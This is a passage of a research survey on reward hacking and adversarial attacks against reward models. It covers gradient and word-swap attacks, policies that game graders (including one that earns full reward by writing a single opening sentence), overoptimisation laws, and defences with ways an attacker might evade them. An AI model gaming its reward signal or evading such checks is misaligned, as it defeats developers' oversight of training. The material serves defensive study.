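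In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a faster version of GCG against Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, using 133-token strings. The best string scored 2.24, which is 1.9 or 2.6 points above the average for a Llama 2 chatbot's responses, depending on which of the paper's printed figures is right. The string's log probability under the chatbot was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token, so the assumed gap of 11.5 is realistic. At β = 0.01, always writing this string would incur a 13.4-point penalty for a gain of at most 2.6 points.

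Kwa and colleagues also considered a policy that writes the string only 1% of the time. Its KL divergence from the chatbot would be 13.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses would produce the same divergence.

### Rewards that defeat any penalty

Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can also fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a response from the starting model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. A policy could write ordinary text almost all the time but raise the share of responses that score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would raise the average reward by about 1.5 at a divergence of only 0.013 nats, even if the high-scoring responses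 were worthless. If the policy instead raised the share that score above one million to one in a million, the gain would be the same and the divergence would be less than 0.0001 nats.

By contrast, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper bound.

To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined how two reward models scored large samples of text. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by the Llama chatbot looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. The penalty therefore seems unlikely to fail completely for these models, but the samples can't rule out extreme scores for texts rarer than one in 16,000.

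### What a policy can sample

The 20-token string in the illustration has to score only 2.3 higher than a good answer to be more likely than that answer under the best possible policy. But the starting model is about 10^100 times less likely to write the string than the good answer, so no training run would sample it. Reinforcement learning therefore misses short gibberish mainly because the model doesn't sample it, rather than because of the penalty.

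Policies trained without a penalty support this conclusion. Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their policies learned to fool a reasoning grader, yet the Llama-based policy ended up writing fluent refusals. When Bukharin and colleagues deliberately trained a policy for too long on one reward model, the policy's responses were mostly good, with minor quirks. TOMPA also trained without a penalty, but it used a fixed token table to get past the sampling barrier. Its results therefore show what text a reward model would reward, but not that an ordinary policy would write that text.

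A policy might still reach an odd text gradually. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 at each position would appear about 50 times in 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each. If the responses containing it scored above their group's average, training would make it more common, and another odd token could follow. But each step has to raise the reward noticeably, so this process would not find a string that scores highly only when complete, like "zx zx" in the toy example.

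### Training on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on process reward models in the ordinary way, without trying to attack them. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on AIME 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the reward. They tracked the share of correct answers separately.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3% to 4%. As an estimate of the probability of success, the score was at least 20 times too high. The low accuracy is less informative by itself, because a policy this small might not learn to solve AIME problems even with a perfect reward. Training on easier problems would show whether the policy still exploits the reward model when it could earn reward by solving more of them.

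To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on. The rephrasing was meant to keep the mathematics and change only the wording:

| Solutions scored by Skywork | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and the rest to content. Style is a plausible explanation for the 43%, since the same kind of edit lowered the larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. Attributing the remaining 57% to content is doubtful, because a solution's length, number of steps and unfounded claims can all survive rephrasing. That share may include other shortcuts as well as better reasoning.

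The gradient search on this Skywork model had found connectives and formatting tokens, which rephrasing tends to change, so both methods may have exploited the same preference. Counting "Therefore" and "Thus" in the policy's solutions before and after training would be a simple check.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" every time. That sentence contains no mistake for the Qwen model to detect, and the response has no weaker step to lower its score.

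Gradient search, which could only add tokens to a wrong solution, had failed on this model. The policy found a weakness by leaving the solution out, which the search, as set up, could not do.

Neither part of the objection applies to this sentence. Chatbots often begin answers this way, so a policy can easily sample something close to it. A KL penalty would also have done little to stop the policy from using it. Even if the starting model wrote exactly this sentence and then stopped only once in a million tries, the penalty for always doing so would be 0.14 at β = 0.01. The wrong solutions in the gradient experiment averaged 0.658 on the Qwen model before any attack, so a reward of 1.0 would be a gain of about 0.34, which is more than the penalty.

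### Over-optimisation in fluent text

Researchers had measured this kind of failure in ordinary reward models before anyone tried to fool them with gibberish. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern they call overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score:

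best-of-n selection: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly further optimisation undoes it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a / (2b). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses, and return to its starting level at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

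Larger proxy models had a smaller b, and more preference data also reduced the damage. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so Gao and colleagues set it to zero in their other runs. They caution that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

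Choosing the best of 60,000 responses produces a divergence of only about 10 nats from the starting model, while always writing the 20-token string above would require at least 230. The decline under best-of-n therefore occurs entirely in text that the starting model already writes, so optimizing against a reward model can make a policy worse even if the reward model never gives gibberish a high score.

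Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed, independent errors would not produce such a decline. They think the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on quality, so the features a reward model overrates also tend to make responses worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. The study measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses, rather than by a gold score.

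Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they derive that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data contain too little information to guide further optimisation, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

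In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gold score with the smallest proxy followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, though log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%, so the gold score improves slowly as data are added. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies and only selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt from the starting model, so their law doesn't cover text that the starting model would never write.

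### Do attack results predict reward hacking?

Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness was to train against it and see how long reward hacking took to appear. A standard attack would be a useful substitute if its results predicted that time. No published study appears to have tested whether they do across a range of ordinary reward models.

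The closest evidence comes from reward models trained to resist attacks. Policies trained with Bukharin and colleagues' models kept improving for two to three times as many steps, and a language-model judge preferred policies trained with Tamber and colleagues' models. But Tamber and colleagues found no significant difference between policies trained on their medium-strength and high-strength versions. Such training can also change more than resistance to attacks, as the medium-strength version had a lower loss on ordinary preference pairs. These results suggest that fixing weaknesses found by attacks helps, but they don't show that attacks can predict how a reward model without this training will behave.

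*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) offers some evidence that attacks and ordinary training exploit related weaknesses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a fixed reward model, and a detector to recognise its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A policy that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), although it received no direct reward for this. A detector trained on one kind of task helped to suppress exploits on others. The attacker was itself a policy, so the result provides little evidence about strings found with gradients.

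The two process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues used for training provide contrary evidence. The gradient attack succeeded on the small Skywork model and failed on the Qwen model, yet the policy trained on the Qwen model collapsed completely. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the Qwen result shows that a failed attack doesn't guarantee safe training.

A proper test would take perhaps 20 reward models, measure how many edits each attack needs, train the same policy on each model and record when a trusted judge's score starts to fall. It should also check whether the edit counts predict that point better than the loss on held-out preference pairs, which takes almost no compute to measure. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this.

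Attacks that produce fluent text, such as word swaps proposed by a masked language model, seem more likely than GCG to predict reward hacking, because a policy could plausibly write that text. Even these attacks would have missed the Qwen model's weakness if they only replaced words in an existing solution. Training a small policy for 100 steps exposed it, so a short training run may be a better test than an attack.

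## Training and filtering against the attacks

A developer who has found texts that fool a reward model can retrain the model to score them lower, or leave it unchanged and add a check that rejects suspicious text or lowers its score. Retraining takes more resources, but its effects are better documented. The hardest test of either defence is an attacker who knows about it and searches again for poor text that scores highly.

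### How attacks enter training

Tamber and colleagues edit each response in a training batch once, for example by swapping a token along the gradient, and penalise the model if the edit raises the score. For a response y and its edited version y′, they add this squared hinge penalty to the usual preference loss:

w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

If y scores 2.0 and y′ scores 2.6, the penalty is 0.36 · w. If y′ scores 2.0 or less, the penalty is zero, however low the score. The weight w sets how strongly the penalty affects training. Nobody has to judge the edited text, because the method assumes that such edits don't improve a response. The same penalty works for crude typing errors and for unrelated sentences inserted into a response.

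Training can also shift the embeddings slightly, which avoids having to choose replacement tokens. The training code adds a random vector no longer than ε to the embeddings, then uses one step of projected gradient descent (PGD) to move that vector in the direction that most raises the preference loss, keeping its length within ε. The model learns to minimise the loss on the original text plus the loss on the shifted version. At the medium setting ε was only about 0.0001, probably far less than the distance between any two tokens' embeddings, so the shifts likely change the input much less than real token swaps would.

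Bukharin and colleagues keep the loss unchanged and add new preference pairs. The rejected response in each pair is an attack found by Adv-RM, their trained attack model, and the chosen one is an ordinary response that the reward model scores above average. If the attack scores 5 and the ordinary response 3, the loss on that pair is 2.13, and training raises the ordinary response's score relative to the attack's until their order reverses. The pair is labeled correctly only if the attack really is the worse response. People confirmed this for 79% to 100% of Adv-RM's attacks on existing reward models, so a minority of such pairs may be mislabeled.

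### Token swaps after training

Tamber and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter reward model with each method at three strengths. The medium strength was the one with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs. They then ran every attack afresh on each trained model. The table gives success rates at medium strength, with average steps in brackets and failures counted as 512 steps:

| Trained against | HotFlip | Crude edits | Masked-language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
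|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% (93.8) | 93.3% (97.9) | 99.3% (48.6) | 2.33% |
| HotFlip swaps | 68.3% (258) | 73.7% (226) | 97.0% (76.2) | 2.04% |
| Crude edits | 88.0% (176) | 67.0% (256) | 96.0% (71.4) | 1.79% |
| Embedding shifts | 92.7% (123) | 89.0% (148) | 98.0% (65.8) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0% (142) | 85.0% (163) | 97.7% (73.5) | 0.03% |
| All four | 64.7% (272) | 62.7% (276) | 97.0% (83.1) | 0.03% |

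HotFlip training nearly tripled the number of steps a HotFlip attack needed, and it helped almost as much against crude edits. Adding the other three methods stopped only 11 more HotFlip attacks out of 300. A fifth method, which trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores, helped so little that Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination.

Swaps proposed by a masked language model still worked on 291 of the 300 answers under either HotFlip training or the combination. As before, some of the edited answers may deserve their higher scores. The training also never included this kind of edit, and training against nonsensical tokens would not obviously help a model resist swaps that fit the sentence.

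Training harder against HotFlip gave more protection. At the highest strength, HotFlip succeeded 42.0% of the time and needed 382 steps, while masked-language-model swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time and needed 140. The held-out loss was still slightly lower than without adversarial training, so the strength could be raised above the medium setting without making that loss worse than the baseline.

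The 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model resisted HotFlip about as well as the HotFlip-trained model, although it has had no adversarial training as far as Tamber and colleagues know. HotFlip succeeded against it in 68.3% of cases and needed 308 steps. It resisted masked-language-model swaps better than the HotFlip-trained model did, with the swaps succeeding in 89.7% of cases and needing 180 steps. Its much larger training set may be the reason, but more data doesn't reliably help, because HotFlip succeeded on 88.0% of answers against the 8-billion-parameter model in the same series.

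All these attacks used the trained model's own scores, and HotFlip also used its gradients, so the defence was tested against an attacker with full access to the model. But none of the attacks was designed to get past this defence in particular, and a longer search would probably succeed more often.

### Why swaps and insertions need separate training

A different kind of attack inserts a sentence into an answer, leaves the rest unchanged, and succeeds if the reward model's score rises at all. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scores a refusal higher after someone adds an opening line that makes it appear to obey a malicious instruction.

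Protection against swaps did not carry over well to insertions, most clearly in the search models that Tamber and colleagues also tested. Their reranker, which sorts search results, scored a relevant passage higher after 21.1% of insertions. Training against crude edits raised that rate to 23.0% at medium strength and 28.9% at low strength. Training against insertions cut it to 0.20%, but HotFlip attacks on that reranker then needed 52.4 steps, down from 61.8.

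Training the reward model against insertions nearly eliminated successful insertions. It also made HotFlip attacks harder, more so than training on embedding shifts did. But HotFlip training reduced successful insertions only from 2.33% to 2.04%. Training on embedding shifts had no consistent effect, with success rates of 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% from the lowest strength to the highest.

The transfer may go only one way because the two attacks do different damage. A swapped token usually breaks a sentence, so the model can reduce the penalty by giving lower scores to broken sentences. An inserted sentence is fluent, and its only fault is that it doesn't belong in the answer. Embedding shifts also leave the number of tokens unchanged, so they never reproduce an insertion. A model that learns to detect material that doesn't belong might also give lower scores to some answers with swapped tokens,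 but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

### The effect on ordinary accuracy

Robustness would be a poor bargain if the model became worse at ranking normal responses. The table gives accuracy before and after the combined training on RewardBench 2 and on PPE, a benchmark of human preferences:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, untreated | 65.3% | 61.3% |
| 3 billion, combined, medium | 65.1% | 60.7% |
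| 3 billion, combined, high | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| 8 billion, untreated | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| 8 billion, combined, medium | 71.4% | 64.2% |
| 8 billion, combined, high | 70.3% | 63.9% |

The smaller model lost a little on average and the larger one gained a little, so neither benchmark gives much reason to avoid the training. It also takes a modest amount of compute, since the combined training of the 3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours on four H100 processors.

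### Retraining on Adv-RM's attacks

Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 attacks to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then train a new attack model against it, add the attacks it finds to the data, and train the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack procedure no longer succeeds.

This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks, because each new attack model learns against the retrained reward model. But every round uses the same kind of search, which still can't find errors that both of its reward models share. Tamber and colleagues point out that the study did not test the retrained models against standard attacks such as token swaps. Adv-RM's attack model is also unlikely to write the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found with TOMPA.

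Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. It rose by almost three points on the harder chat questions and fell by about one point on the easier ones.

Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one (three times, according to the paper's introduction). In the synthetic setting, where a larger reward model acted as the judge, the best score a policy reached was only slightly higher. The main gain was therefore that policies could train for longer before getting worse. A developer who stops training at the right moment would benefit less, but finding that moment requires a trustworthy judge.

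RRM, a simpler method that adds comparisons with random responses to other prompts, was competitive with Adv-RM in the same experiments. Adv-RM's training was still more stable, which suggests that the model learns something from deliberately found attacks that it doesn't learn from random mismatches. The two methods can be combined.

The full procedure took 672 A100-hours, three times the 224 hours for conventional reward-model and policy training. Most of the extra time went on the attack models.

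### REFORM: a reward model that guides its own attacker

REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, introduced, finds its attacks without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. To write a bad response that scores highly, it starts with a language model trained on reversed preferences, which writes bad responses by design. At each position the search takes that model's five most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

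r(x, text so far) + α · log P(token)

where P is the language model's probability for the token and α sets how much fluency counts. A normally trained model and the opposite goal produce good responses that score too low. Reward models learn to score complete responses, so the score of a half-written one is only a rough guide.

REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training most. It keeps the responses that reverse the reward model's ranking, pairs them correctly and trains a new model from scratch. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

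| | Anthropic HH | PKU Beavertails |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs, original | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Training pairs, REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Training pairs, RRM | 340,296 | 591,256 |
| Test accuracy, original | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Test accuracy, REFORM | 62.69% | 67.01% |

The datasets grew by almost exactly 10%, as expected if every selected pair produced two new ones. The filter for real failures therefore seems to have removed almost nothing, although the paper reports that the search did not always find a high-scoring bad response. The losses in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, since each test used 512 pairs and the standard error is about two percentage points.

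The reward model had to be trained from scratch. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing Beavertails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty to keep the model's internal activations near their old values raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

To measure robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model pad responses, capitalise or misspell harmful words, and repeat harmful phrases. On average, the REFORM models lost less accuracy than the original or RRM models, although they did slightly worse with capitals. According to the paper's formula, the test edits the better response and checks whether it still scores higher than the worse one. This measures whether edits lower the scores of good responses, whereas an attacker wants to raise the scores of bad ones. The edits were also fixed in advance, so the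 result doesn't show whether a new guided search would fail on the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim general robustness.

### Process reward models

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains the reward model together with its attacker, a generator that corrupts correct steps, in the game described earlier. The generator gets +1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches and −1 for a step that is still correct. The reward model gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The two take turns, with five updates per turn. Half of the reward model's examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model doesn't forget old errors.

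A program decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. A valid step written in an unusual way could fail that comparison, and the reward model would then learn to reject it.

The results measure how useful the trained model is for guiding a solver's choice of steps. The paper reports that accuracy across five benchmarks and four solvers was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best competing process reward model. It also claims a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, but its table shows gains there of 1.2 to 4.7 points.

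The benefit in reinforcement learning looks larger. These are accuracies for Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, trained on the MATH dataset with different rewards:

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | JEEBench | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 53.0% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% | 59.8% |
| Best competing process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% | 61.4% |
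| Adversarially trained model | 86.8% | 58.6% | 65.7% |

The solver gave more correct answers as training progressed, the opposite of what Tiwari and colleagues saw when their policies exploited process reward models. But this solver was much stronger and its problems were easier, so the adversarial training may explain little of the difference.

The main results don't include an attack success rate, so they can't be compared with those of Tamber and colleagues. The generator acts as a continually updated attacker during training, but it only corrupts single steps. This wouldn't teach the model to give a low score to a response that contains no solution, like the one-sentence reply that earned full reward from the Qwen model. The paper also reports that the trained model accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, perhaps because the generator rarely produced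 that error.

### What hardened reward models did for chatbots

Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies with untreated and hardened reward models of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, in both orders. These are the results for the policies with hardened reward models:

| Strength of combined training | β | Won | Tied | Lost |
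|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

Excluding ties, policies trained with the hardened reward model won 52% to 54% of comparisons. Their average advantage, on the judge's scale from −2 to 2, was 0.07 to 0.10 points, which is statistically significant but small compared with the gain from ordinary training. At β = 0.01, the policy trained with the unhardened reward model beat the starting model by 0.29 points, and hardening raised that to 0.34.

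The policies trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model per token. This and the judge's preferences are consistent with less reward hacking. Better ranking of ordinary answers is a weaker explanation, because the high-strength reward model had a slightly higher held-out loss than the untreated one (0.158 against 0.157) and its policies still did better. The significance test accounts for differences between prompts but not between training runs, so repeating the training with new random seeds would make the result more reliable. Using human judges would also help, since a language-model judge may share some of the reward model's biases.

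REFORM's effect on policies was similarly modest. Selecting the best of 16 responses with its reward model gave slightly less harmful answers, by Gemini's ratings, and they stayed about as readable.

### Rejecting improbable text

A much cheaper defence is to have a language model read each response and reject it if the text is too improbable. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability per token)

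An answer with an average log probability of −1 per token has a perplexity of about 2.7. The string that Kwa and colleagues found against Starling averaged about −10, a perplexity of over 20,000. A perplexity filter with any sensible threshold would reject it, and would probably also reject most strings that GCG builds from filler tokens.

Because perplexity is based on an average, though, it can miss a short bad passage. If 20 of the 300 tokens in an answer have a log probability of −11 and the rest average −1, the perplexity rises only from 2.7 to 5.3. Checking short windows of text would expose the swapped tokens. TOMPA's output could also pass a perplexity filter because it is repetitive, which also reduces its KL penalty. To catch it, a filter would have to check the first appearance of each fragment or count repetitions separately.

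A perplexity filter would miss most fluent attacks. Swaps chosen by a masked language model stay fairly readable, so the filter would catch them less often than HotFlip's. Responses that repeat the prompt, one of the weaknesses Adv-RM exposed, would pass because they are easy to predict. The sentence the Qwen model favoured and the invented refusals that fooled reasoning graders would also pass. A strict threshold would also reject some good answers, such as those containing unusual names or a randomly generated password.

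An attacker who knows of the filter can add the log probability to the search objective. REFORM's guided search already does this, and it considers only the five most probable tokens at each position. With this limit, the search sometimes failed to produce a high-scoring bad response. Raising the limit to ten or more made it succeed more often but made the text less readable. This suggests that requiring fluency makes the search harder without stopping it, though it isn't a direct test of a filter.

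When a policy is being trained, the filter largely duplicates the effect of the KL penalty. It would be more useful against an outsider who submits text for scoring.

### Asking several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Bukharin and colleagues tested two versions, the plain average and the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

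combined score = mean − λ · standard deviation

Suppose two reward models, both rescaled to an average of 0, give a text +6 and −2. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so with λ = 1 the combined score is −2. Another text that gets +2 from both models has a combined score of 2.

Such a combination should catch nearly everything that Adv-RM finds with the same two models, because Adv-RM searches for text that one of them scores very low. The combination misses any text that both models overrate. Reward models built on the same base model are especially likely to share errors, given the biases that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma.

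Subtracting disagreement from every reward would also add noise to the ranking of ordinary responses. The difference between two reward models' scores predicted the judge's score well on Adv-RM's texts (a correlation of −0.70) but hardly at all on ordinary responses (−0.05). Penalizing disagreement only above a high threshold would fit this evidence better.

Adv-RM's weighted difference depends mostly on the second model's score, so the −0.70 correlation may show that the second model gave bad text low scores, more than that disagreement itself is a warning sign. The standard deviation in the ensemble formula, by contrast, weights both models equally.

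In policy training, Adv-RM's reward models matched or beat both ensembles in the synthetic setting and gave the most stable training with real preference data. Bukharin and colleagues also cite earlier studies, including *Helping or Herding?*, as evidence that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. Training a policy on an ensemble's combined score in effect tests the ensemble against an attacker who knows about the defence. A dedicated attacker could go further by training a TOMPA-style model on the combined score, which requires only access to that score.

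### Correcting the reward from inside the model

Two methods from 2026 use the reward model's internal activations. Beigi and colleagues apply the detector described in the previous section during policy training and lower the reward of any response it flags as a likely exploit. The policy trains on this corrected reward, so it is rewarded for finding exploits that the detector misses.

*HARVE* (2026) changes the final row of weights, which turns the network's last vector h into the reward w · h. It compares the vectors for a small set of good responses and matched "hacked" ones to find directions that go with hacking. With a single such direction d of length 1, removing it from the weights gives

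new w = w − (w · d) · d

If the weights w are (2, 1) and the removed direction d is (1, 0), the new weights are (0, 1). A trick that moves h by 3 along d used to add 6 points to the score and now adds nothing. Any real sign of quality along d also stops counting, so the choice of directions matters. *HARVE* removes several directions at once and needs no further training.

The same study introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. It reports that the edit improved robustness across eight reward models, outperformed fine-tuning and preserved the models' general ability. The edit can't remove a weakness that lies outside the chosen directions, and the benchmark's fixed pairs don't reveal such weaknesses. Running HotFlip or TOMPA on the edited models would show whether an attacker can find another direction.
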